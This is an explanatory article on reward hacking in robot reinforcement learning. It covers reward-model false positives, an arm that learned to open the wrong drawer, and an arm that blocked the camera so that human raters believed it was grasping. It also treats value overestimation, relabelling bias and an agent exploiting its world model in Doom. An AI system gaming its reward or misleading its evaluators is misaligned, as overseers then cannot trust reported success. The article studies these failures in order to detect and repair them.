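In a standard example from 2017, DeepMind researchers used a variant of DDPG, a model-free actor-critic method, to train a simulated arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. An arm rewarded only for the finished stack would almost never receive the reward by chance, so they added partial rewards for steps along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. One of these depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which rises when the arm lifts the brick but also when the brick lands upside down. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which is easier than grasping and lifting it.

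OpenAI described an experiment with the other arm the same year, in which people watched short clips of the arm's behaviour and picked the better ones. The arm was supposed to learn from these choices to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives a similar example of a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task. It also cites a catalogue by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues of dozens of real cases. In the Lego case a hand-written formula was wrong, and in the grasping case people misjudged a picture. Each arm had to do something like its exploit by chance before training could reinforce it, and neither worked it out in advance.

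### How goals admit false positives

Writing a shaped reward for every task is laborious, so designers increasingly use a *reward model*, a learned network that scores the robot's behaviour from camera images. They specify the goal with a picture, examples of success or an instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods. All of them can produce *false positives*, high scores for behaviour that fails the task.

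When the goal is given as an image of the finished task, the reward is usually the similarity between that image and the current camera image. The designers don't need to describe the goal in words, but the robot can earn reward for anything that makes the two images alike. An overall similarity score can give little weight to a small difference that decides whether the task is done, such as a drawer still shut at the edge of the picture. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that visual goals are also sensitive to changes in viewpoint, the robot's body, the appearance of objects and the layout of the scene, and that similar-looking states can mean different things depending on what happened earlier. For example, a closed cupboard looks the same whether the plates are inside it or still in the sink.

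A success classifier is a network trained on examples of successful and failed attempts. Liang and colleagues note that it can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover. If every failed example shows an arm missing the handle, the classifier isn't trained to treat opening the wrong drawer as a failure. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the policy keeps changing and may start to fail in ways the examples don't include.

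Instructions are the most common way to state a goal, according to Zhang and colleagues, though language often leaves out physical details that matter. The wording can also change the score a reward model gives. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) kept 2,390 recordings of real robots fixed and reworded their instructions. Discarding rewordings that seemed to change the meaning left 21,673 variants. The reward models scored each recording from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a contradiction when the same recording scored 1 or 2 with one wording and 4 or 5 with another.

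The most disruptive rewordings generally changed a description of an action into a description of the desired result, or the reverse. With these rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores to 61 per cent of the recordings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16 per cent. RoboReward-4B, a much smaller model trained on scored robot attempts, did so for 9 per cent. Larger general-purpose models were not reliably more consistent. A robot trained with a single wording never encounters the contradiction and learns from whatever scores that wording produces.

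In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on such scores from a vision-language model, which classified at each step whether a nut-assembly task was complete. The model often marked the task complete too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

Many reward models score progress as well as final success. They often learn from successful demonstrations, in which later frames are nearly always closer to the goal, so a score that merely rises with time would fit the training data well. To separate progress from the passage of time, Liang and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots and compared cases that a careless score would confuse:

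- a motion that has its intended effect and one that doesn't
- an object in the right place and one in the wrong place
- a result that lasts and one that is later undone
- a camera view that shows the outcome and one that hides it

The best of the 27 evaluators tested gave final scores good enough for choosing among finished attempts. Step-by-step scores tracked how long an attempt had been running more closely than what it had achieved. No evaluator flagged that the view needed to judge success was missing, which is the weakness the grasping arm exploited in 2017.

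A reward model that is good enough for sorting recordings may still be a poor reward for training, because training produces more of whatever scores well instead of choosing among existing attempts. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the harder a policy optimises against a reward model, the more faithful the model needs to be to the task. Designers also apply reward models to images generated by a world model, which adds another source of error.

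### Which behaviours become more frequent

Not every false positive grows during training. A formula from work on language models predicts which ones will. Suppose engineers start with a policy $\pi_0$ that sometimes succeeds, and tune it to earn more reward without straying too far from its original behaviour. Let $\tau$ stand for one whole attempt and $r(\tau)$ for its score. The quantity to maximise is

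$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily a difference counts. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another cannot help, so $r(\tau) - \beta \log[\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)]$ must be equal for all attempts. Solving for the new policy gives

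$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

The new policy is the old one with each attempt reweighted by its exponentiated reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes the optimisation stronger and the reweighting more uneven.

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to a simulated arm instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The initial policy succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts. In 14 per cent it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open, and in most of the rest it achieved little. A reward model called Robometer gave the three outcomes very different average scores. The last column below shows the formula's effect if every attempt receives the average score for its outcome and $\beta = 0.5$, a value chosen for illustration.

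| Outcome | Share at the start | Average score | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Opens the upper drawer instead | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | about 0.18 | 47% |

Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores slightly less than success. It only has to score more than the attempts it replaces, and most of those are fumbles. For weak optimisation this can be stated exactly. If $p(c)$ is the share of attempts with outcome $c$, then

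$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

in the limit of large $\beta$. An outcome grows when its average score is above the average for all attempts, which here was 0.32. Under strong optimisation the averages matter less than which outcome holds the very highest scores.

### An arm that learned to open the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested whether real training follows this pattern by tuning *diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and refine it over several steps into a short sequence of motions. They used PPO, a model-free actor-critic method that limits how far each update moves the policy. Each training run adjusted all 252 million parameters of the network that refines the noise, over 5,040 simulated attempts. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success, based on eight camera frames from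 each attempt. Comparison runs started from the same policy but used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

With Robometer, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9, and both increased in all five runs. With the simulator's signal, success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is small enough to be chance. Results were similar to Robometer's with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, where success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

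The team then ran the policies on a Franka Research 3, a physical robot arm, in front of a matching cabinet. They tested the initial policy and three trained policies for each reward. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, with no further training on the robot.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, Franka | Wrong drawer, Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
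| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 percentage points more common after Robometer training than after training on the simulator's measurement. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the difference is fairly clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain.

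Whether the Robometer policy is better than the one it started from depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If that is no worse than fumbling, the policy has improved, though less than it could have. If it does as much harm as a success does good, the increases in successes and wrong-drawer openings cancel out, and the training produced no net improvement. The simulator-trained policy does better either way.

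Most of the extra wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that would previously have been fumbles. In a related set of runs, which started from a policy already tuned on learned rewards, the researchers compared the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 fumbles became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Training mainly taught the arm to pull drawers open, but gave it too little incentive to choose the right one.

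### Why the usual checks missed it

Engineers commonly trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and if the robot succeeds more often as training goes on. Robometer passed both checks. Given one random success and one random failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were fumbles, which are easy to recognise, so the average hid its poor performance on harder cases. It scored the success higher 91 per cent of the time against fumbles, but 54 per cent against wrong-drawer failures, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

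Luo and colleagues traced the error by scoring the same recordings under different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, scores fell almost to zero. When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer above those that opened the top one. Its scores reflected the type of task, but it didn't link the words "middle" and "top" to the right drawers. Subtracting the score under one instruction from the score under the other didn't help, because the difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

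Rising success hid the problem only because the optimisation was fairly mild. A simpler set-up kept the diffusion policy fixed and trained only the choice among 24 noise sequences to feed it, which let the learner concentrate on the few sequences with the highest scores. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54, so tracking the success rate would have revealed the problem. Milder optimisation does not solve the problem, however, since wrong-drawer failures in the main experiment grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

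### Predicting and removing the exploit

A second task tested whether the formula could predict exploitation before training. The arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position and ignored its colour, so stacking the decoy came at the expense of stacking the target. In this task, stacking the decoy could become more common only if it scored higher than stacking the target, not just higher than the fumbles.

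When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer scored a stack higher if the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would amplify the error only if the decoy was in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent with the decoy there, but fell from 18 per cent to zero when the cubes were swapped, and the arm then succeeded in most attempts.

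In a third arrangement the near-red decoy stood in the favoured position again, but half the training attempts used a blue decoy, which Robometer scored poorly. The policy chose the same position for both colours, and the low scores for blue outweighed the high scores for near-red. Wrong stacks disappeared with both decoys, as predicted. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a related effect in language models, where prompts share one set of parameters and training on some can amplify or suppress exploitation on others. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A robot policy that serves many tasks also shares parameters across them, so an exploit learned on one task may spread to the others or be suppressed by them.

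Engineers can use the same reasoning to run a test before training. They record the initial policy's attempts, label the outcomes, score every attempt with the reward model, and check whether the failure they are worried about scores above the attempts it could replace. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run, and predicted correctly in all nine sets of runs where the researchers applied it. They made seven of the nine predictions before training.

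The repair changes the frames that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the software copies the recorded simulator states, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frames again. If the arm opened the upper drawer when the instruction named another, the new frames show the upper drawer in its original position, and the attempt no longer looks like progress. Training on these scores left wrong-drawer failures at 16 per cent in simulation and 10.8 per cent on the Franka, close to the results with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the same training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent.

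A cruder rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an object the instruction didn't name moved, cut successes on the drawers from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer slightly, so the rule cancelled their reward too. The re-rendering avoids this, but it needs a simulator that records where everything is. It also assumes that the instruction names every object the robot should move. If the robot has to shift a box to reach the drawer and the instruction mentions only the drawer, the re-rendered frames would show the box in its original place, blocking the drawer.

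The evidence covers two tasks. In the drawer task, the upper drawer was already partly open, which probably made the wrong behaviour easy to discover.

### A loophole has to be found first

The reweighting formula multiplies each attempt's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an attempt with zero probability stays at zero however large its reward would have been. The drawer exploit quickly became more frequent because the arm was already opening the wrong drawer in one in seven attempts.

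A robot may never find a rare loophole. In 5,040 attempts, a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred attempts will appear about 50 times, but one that occurs once in ten thousand has only about a 40 per cent chance of appearing at all, if its frequency doesn't change. Even if it does appear, a single lucky attempt may have little effect, because PPO uses each batch of attempts for one round of updates and then collects new ones.

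This limit is weaker than it looks because the policy changes as it learns. For this reason, Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first approximation. When they reweighted the recorded drawer attempts one by one, the formula predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points, but they rose by an average of 10.2 points across eight training runs. Partial rewards can also lead a robot to a loophole in small steps. An arm that would never flip a brick in one motion may still learn to flip it if tilting it slightly earns slightly more reward.

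Designers also cannot keep a robot safe simply by restricting exploration, because a robot that explores too little to find the loophole may never find the intended behaviour either. The simulator's measurement improved the drawer policy, for example, partly because the policy already opened the right drawer 17 per cent of the time.

### More capable learners

A more capable policy can carry out more behaviours, including ones that exploit the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings. They used three model-free algorithms: PPO to control traffic and set pandemic restrictions, SAC to dose insulin, and IMPALA to play the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained policies of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

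In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true return. In four of those five, the return dropped suddenly as the kind of behaviour changed, which the researchers call a *phase transition*. One of these cases involved self-driving cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward measured the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop the self-driving cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then kept their speed, so the average rose even though the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

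A policy can also be made more capable while keeping the network fixed. Letting a car choose its acceleration more precisely left the proxy return about the same but lowered the true return. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true return and then lowered it. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most settings, so a proxy can agree with the true objective on ordinary behaviour and still fail when a policy is trained to maximise it.

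Greater capability doesn't always cause harm. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, and the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. The insulin result also depends on a debatable choice of true objective. The proxy was the patient's health risk and the true objective was the cost of treatment, so the larger policies that Pan and colleagues count as failing did reduce that risk.

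None of these settings involved a robot arm, and the study included no model-based learners. Its sudden shifts do reveal a gap in the test that Luo and colleagues propose. That test scores failures the initial policy already produces, so it would flag the stopped car only if a car had stopped in some early attempts. In the traffic experiment, the smaller policies' behavior gave little indication of how the larger ones would behave.

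## How errors in value estimates mislead a learner

A robot with a sound reward can still learn the wrong behaviour, because most model-free learners do not maximise reward directly. They favour the actions with the highest estimated values. These estimates are learned, like the world model that a planner searches through, so the robot can settle on an action only because its estimate is too high.

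### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose a gripper can make ten different motions that are all equally good, with true value $V$. The critic's estimate for motion $i$ is $V + \epsilon_i$, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. None of the ten estimates is biased, but Q-learning uses the highest one. The chance that all ten errors fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{10}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance for a single error. The largest error therefore averages

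$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \epsilon_i\right] = \int x \, d\!\left[\Phi(x)^{10}\right] \approx 1.54.$$

*Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) explains that Q-learning estimates the expected maximum of its value estimates when it should estimate the maximum expected value. Suppose a robot chooses among equally good motions, and the errors in its value estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest estimate will then exceed the true value by an average of 0.56 for two motions and 2.51 for a hundred.

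The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors aren't normal or independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider $m$ equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of $C$. They prove that the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, which is a third for ten actions and $C = 1$. The errors matter because they differ between actions, since overrating every action equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

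They also looked for overestimation in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network, on six Atari games. They compared the network's value estimates with the discounted return its best policy actually earned. The estimates were consistently too high, and extremely so in two games, where the scores fell when the overestimation began. A correction that reduced the overestimation also improved the policies.

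### How the error reaches earlier states

Q-learning moves its estimate for each action towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

An overestimate in the next state $s'$ enters the estimate for the state before it, and then the one before that. Errors move backward in the same way as value does in *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a classroom program in which an agent crosses a small grid and students watch value move back from the goal by one cell per visit.

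If taking the maximum adds an overestimate of $b$ at every step, the total $n$ steps before the end is

$$b\left(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^n\right) = \frac{b\gamma(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For example, the drawer might be 50 steps from opening, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the arm has ten equally good actions at each step and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.01, then $b$ is 0.0154 and the total is 0.60. The critic therefore values the state at about 1.21 instead of 0.61, although opening the drawer earns at most 1. Further training averages out some of this noise, but the remaining error usually differs between states, so bootstrapping also passes back wrong comparisons between them.

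### Values for actions the robot never tried

A robot that acts on an overestimate can correct it. For example, if the critic overestimates the value of tugging a drawer handle sideways, the arm tugs, the drawer stays shut, and the estimate falls.

Reusing old data weakens this correction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes learners that use only the latest policy's experience, learners that add each policy's experience to a replay buffer, and offline learners, which train on a fixed dataset without acting.

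Suppose the buffer holds thousands of straight pulls and no sideways tugs. Q-learning values the state in which the gripper holds the handle by taking the highest estimate over all actions, including the tug, whose value the network has to extrapolate. If that value is 0.9 and the pulls are worth 0.6, the target uses 0.9. No recorded transition contains the result of a tug, so further training never compares the 0.9 with an outcome. Researchers call this *extrapolation error*.

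The underlying problem is *distributional shift*, a mismatch between the data and the behaviour the learner is evaluating. Levine and colleagues call it one of the central challenges of offline learning and say that powerful networks generally make it worse. An example by van Hasselt and colleagues shows how, using curves fitted to exact values at a few sampled states. A more flexible curve passed through every sample but was less accurate between them, which produced larger overestimates.

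### Cautious critics

*Double Q-learning* trains two critics and uses one to pick the action and the other to score it. If their errors are independent, the second critic does not tend to overrate the action that the first one picked. The value estimate can even be slightly too low, as *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes, because the picked action is not always the best one. Double DQN avoids training a second critic by using an older copy of the same network. The copy shares many of the network's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial.

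Many robot learners train two critics and use the lower estimate. *CIDER* (2026), a method for robots that learn in one physical setting after another, uses the target

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{i \in \{1,2\}} Q_i(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right),$$

where the policy supplies $a'$ and the last term encourages it to keep its actions varied. The table shows what such choices would do to the ten equally good motions, if all errors were independent.

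| How the learner scores the motions | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| One critic | 1.54 |
| Average of two critics | 1.09 |
| Lower of two critics | 0.67 |
| Lowest of four critics | About 0 |
| One critic picks, another scores | 0 |

Averaging a finite number of critics never removes the bias completely (*Maxmin Q-learning*, 2020). In this example, using the lowest estimate from more than four critics would underestimate the value. Real critics also learn from the same buffer, so their errors are not independent. If they all overestimate the value of the sideways tug, the lowest estimate is also too high.

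Another approach keeps untried actions out of the critic's training targets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Learning while Deploying* to train one vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes images and an instruction, on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. The robots performed eight tasks, ranging from restocking shelves to making tea. For each next state, a network predicts the distribution of the critic's scores over the actions recorded in the buffer. The target uses a high percentile of that distribution, which favours good recorded actions without evaluating untried ones. The method uses a lower percentile where the distribution is more spread out. The critic also has two output heads, and training uses the lower of their estimates.

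The policy update follows the reweighting formula from the drawer experiment, with the critic's value in place of the reward. Overrated actions still gain probability, but the starting policy limits how much. The buffer held demonstrations and earlier successes and failures, and the fleet added its own attempts, along with corrections by human operators.

Each online method had four hours on the fleet, or about 60 robot-hours of data. On the four long tasks, which take three to five minutes, the full system scored 0.91. The same system without online training scored 0.79, and the other methods scored between 0.68 and 0.77. The full system averaged 0.95 over all eight tasks, but graders gave partial credit for individual steps in the long tasks, so this is not a plain success rate. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the cautious value estimates.

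### Demonstrations and human corrections

*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) restricts the robot's choice more tightly. Its actor imitates only the motions of human operators in successful episodes. The critic learns from all the data, including failures, and considers several motions that the actor proposes, then picks the one it rates highest. The robot therefore cannot choose a motion that the actor never proposes, however much the critic overrates it.

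On three real tasks that needed precise placement, this system's success rate was 34, 10 and 16 percentage points higher than that of an imitation learner that also used human corrections. Part of the gain came from the data, because operators started many episodes from positions where the robot had failed before. The system picks the proposal with the highest estimated value, so it also takes a maximum over noisy estimates. This step raised success only in later rounds, when the critic had been trained on enough of the robot's own attempts.

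Demonstrations help most when the robot rarely succeeds by itself. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), the policy succeeded in only 2 to 5 per cent of early attempts. The replay buffer therefore started with demonstrations, and a fifth of each training batch came from a second buffer that held only successful episodes. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) fits the critic to the returns that followed each recorded action instead of bootstrapping. This stops errors from passing between states, but the values reflect the mixture of robot and human behaviour in the buffer.

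If an operator rescues a robot arm whenever it drifts off course, attempts that include drifting still end in success, and the critic may wrongly learn to rate drifting highly. In the experiments by Ankile and colleagues, the robot and operator together completed 98 per cent of supervised episodes, so the critic would have had few failures to learn from if the researchers hadn't also recorded attempts without help.

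Corrections don't guarantee success either. HiL-SERL, an actor-critic method that uses them, reached a 94 per cent success rate on a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, but only 2 per cent when the starting positions varied more widely. The experiment does not show how much of that drop came from the critic.

### Hindsight relabelling

A robot that earns reward only at its goal learns little from attempts that miss. *Hindsight relabelling* makes use of those attempts by treating the state the robot reached as the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as Hindsight Experience Replay. If an arm tries to push a block to one spot but pushes it to another, the algorithm stores the attempt as a successful push to the second spot.

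Relabelling can make risky actions look safe. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid with a short path across a patch that stops the robot 75 per cent of the time. Suppose a robot takes this path 100 times, arriving 25 times and getting stuck 75 times. Relabelling turns the 75 failures into successful trips to the patch, so they no longer count against the path. Every relabelled attempt that has the original destination as its goal is then a success.

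Algorithms usually keep the original goal for some samples, for example one in five. If a path reaches the destination 25 per cent of the time, then out of 100 samples, 20 keep the destination as their goal, and 5 of those succeed. If the other 80 take the place where the attempt ended as their goal, that place is the destination for 20 of them, and all 20 count as successes. The destination is therefore the goal in 40 samples, and 25 of those, or about 63 per cent, are successes, well above the path's true rate of 25 per cent.

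Schramm and colleagues derive the general form of this *survivorship bias*. Leaving out the dependence on the policy and the time remaining, it is Bayes' rule:

$$p(s' \mid s, a, g) = \frac{p(g \mid s')}{p(g \mid s, a)} \, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here $g$ is the relabelled goal. Next states that lead to $g$ appear too often in the data, and those that lead elsewhere appear too rarely. On the short path, successful passages are overrepresented by a factor of $1/0.25 = 4$.

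*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) gives an extreme case in which one action moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Relabelling counts wherever the agent lands as a goal the action reached, and the learner ends up choosing that action every time. The paper also proves that the bias disappears if each action has only one possible result. Many simulated tasks meet this condition, but a real robot's action can have different results, for example when a gripper slips.

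Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by weighting the samples to cancel the ratio in the formula. In simulation, they trained a mobile arm to throw a ball that wind blew off course half the time. The arm succeeded in 55 per cent of throws with ordinary relabelling and 75 per cent with the correction. A simulated car learned to run red lights with ordinary relabelling and to wait with the correction. A physical wheeled robot whose shorter route could be blocked scored 4 out of 10 with ordinary relabelling and 6 out of 10 with the correction, but there were too few trials to establish a difference.

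Oversampling successful episodes, as in the buffer that supplies a fifth of each batch, should cause a milder form of the same bias when outcomes are random.

### Critics in model-based learners

Dreamer and other model-based learners that use a critic share some of these errors. The proof by van Hasselt and colleagues covers estimation errors from any source, so the highest of several noisy value estimates is too high whether the critic learned from real or imagined experience. In both cases, bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states.

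A model-based learner can use its world model to predict the result of an action the robot hasn't tried, such as a sideways tug. This gives the critic a target that the buffer could not supply, but the prediction is as unchecked as the value estimate it replaces until the robot tries the tug. A model-based learner can also have an advantage when outcomes are random. A dynamics model fitted to every recorded transition can learn that the patch stops the robot three times in four, because those transitions are not selected by how the attempt ended. The learner can still inherit the bias from such selection if it trains its critic on relabelled goals.

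### Poor optimisation or a wrong objective

A robot's behaviour alone may not reveal whether its learning or its reward is at fault. Jueng demonstrates this on a grid of 25 cells. The goal is eight steps from the start and has a reward of +10, each ordinary step has a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. A pit four steps from the start ends the attempt and normally has a reward of −10. Jueng changed the pit's reward to +5 and then to +20, and ran Q-learning ten times with each.

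| Pit reward | Best return via the goal | Best return via the pit | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Enters the pit in all 10 runs |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Enters the pit in all 10 runs |

The best policy heads for the pit only when the pit's reward exceeds 7.774. With a reward of +20, a learner that chooses the pit has found the best policy for a wrong reward. With +5, the goal is still worth more, so a learner that chooses the pit has failed to optimise. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the attempt, so the agent rarely gets far enough for the goal's value to propagate back to the start. As a result, it underestimates the value of the route to the goal.

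Jueng therefore says that only the +20 case is reward hacking. But the +5 reward is also misspecified, because it ranks entering the pit above wandering around the grid, while the original reward ranked wandering higher. The misspecified reward made the pit attractive, and poor exploration kept the agent from finding something better.

Jueng could tell the cases apart by calculating the best policy exactly, which is impossible for a robot in a kitchen. Comparing the critic's estimates with real returns, as van Hasselt and colleagues did, would not help, because a critic could value the pit correctly in both cases. It is more useful to compare the learned behaviour with a demonstration of the intended behaviour. If the demonstration earns more proxy reward, as a trip to the goal does in the +5 case, the learner has optimised poorly, and adding the demonstration to the replay buffer may help.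 If it earns less, as in the +20 case, the designers have to change the reward.

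## How planners and policies exploit a learned world model

A robot with a sound reward and an accurate critic can still choose bad actions if it relies on a poor model of the dynamics. The robot with the twenty blocks tried to scoop them all up at once because its model wrongly predicted that this would work. Its planner compared only three behaviours, but a planner for a real arm may compare thousands of action sequences before each movement, and a policy that learns from imagined rollouts is updated many times. As a result, even a rare error in the model can determine what the robot does.

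### How the search finds the errors

The model is trained on recorded transitions, so it is most accurate for the kinds of behaviour that produced them. The optimiser then searches for behaviour with a high predicted return, whether or not the data covers that behaviour. The highest predicted return is usually too high, just as the highest of several noisy value estimates is. The model's errors tend to be largest where data is scarce, so the search moves towards states the robot has rarely visited.

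Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) review several years of their own robot experiments in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call exploitation of the learned model a primary, well-known challenge for model-based learning. Some of their robots rearranged objects and folded clothes by planning with a video prediction model. The planner could exploit errors in the model and in the reward, which made the robots' performance inconsistent.

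An inequality from Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a predicted improvement can turn into a real loss. As before, $J$ is a policy's real return and $\hat{J}$ its predicted return. If practice in the model changes policy $\pi$ into $\pi'$, then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge \left[\hat{J}(\pi') - \hat{J}(\pi)\right] - \left|J(\pi') - \hat{J}(\pi')\right| - \left|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\right|.$$

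The real improvement in return is at least the predicted improvement minus the sizes of the model's errors on the old and new policies. Suppose the model predicts a return of 52 for the old policy and 70 for the new one, but the real returns are 50 and 40. The predicted gain is 18, but the return actually falls by 10. The error on the old policy is small because the robot has just collected data with it, but the error on the new policy can be large because the robot has no data from it yet and training favoured it for its high predicted return.

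### How errors compound

An imagined rollout feeds each prediction into the next one, so an early error affects everything that follows. Suppose a model misplaces the gripper by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and any position error already present grows by at most a factor $L$ per step. After $n$ steps the error is at most

$$\epsilon\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}\right).$$

The table gives this limit for an error of one millimetre per step.

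| Length of rollout | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 mm | 5 mm | 6 mm |
| 15 steps | 8 mm | 15 mm | 32 mm |
| 50 steps | 10 mm | 50 mm | 1,164 mm |

The factor is below 1 when the situation evens out small differences, such as when a drawer's runners guide it back into line, and above 1 when the situation is unstable, such as when pushing a tall bottle that may tip over. The factor's value hardly matters over five steps, but over fifty it determines whether the prediction is usable.

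Contact between objects can suddenly increase the prediction error. If the model misplaces the gripper by three millimetres, the imagined finger may hook behind the drawer's handle while the real finger slides past it. Ibarz and colleagues note that predicted and real motions can diverge quickly after a contact even when the single-step error is small. The rollout may also reach a state unlike anything in the data, where the next prediction is even less accurate.

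Model errors can compound over a rollout, so longer rollouts can differ more from reality. Exploitation occurs when the optimiser selects rollouts whose errors make the predicted reward too high. Compounding errors can also lead the model to predict a failure that would never happen, but the optimiser discards those rollouts.

### A game agent that made fireballs vanish

The best-known example comes from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs shot by monsters on the far side of a room in the video game Doom. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

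The training data came from 10,000 recorded games in which the agent moved at random. One network learned to compress each image, and a second learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained the agent entirely inside this model, searching for the controller that survived longest. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, compared with about six million in the two networks.

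In early experiments, the agent found movements that kept the imagined monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts. It could also move in a way that made a fireball disappear as it began to form. These movements have no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the agent received the model's hidden state as an input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This made it easier for the agent to find movements that manipulated the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later account of the case, adds that a neural network's complexity gives an agent more to exploit.

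To counter this, they made the model more random. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to several possible outcomes, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how often it picks the less likely ones. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
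| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect scores in their models had learned nothing useful for playing it. Anyone who picked an agent by its score in its own model would have chosen one of these two.

At the lowest temperature, the model almost always produced the most likely outcome, and the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. Every policy survived, so the optimiser had nothing to learn from. The vanishing fireballs were a different problem, because the optimiser had to find the particular movements that caused them.

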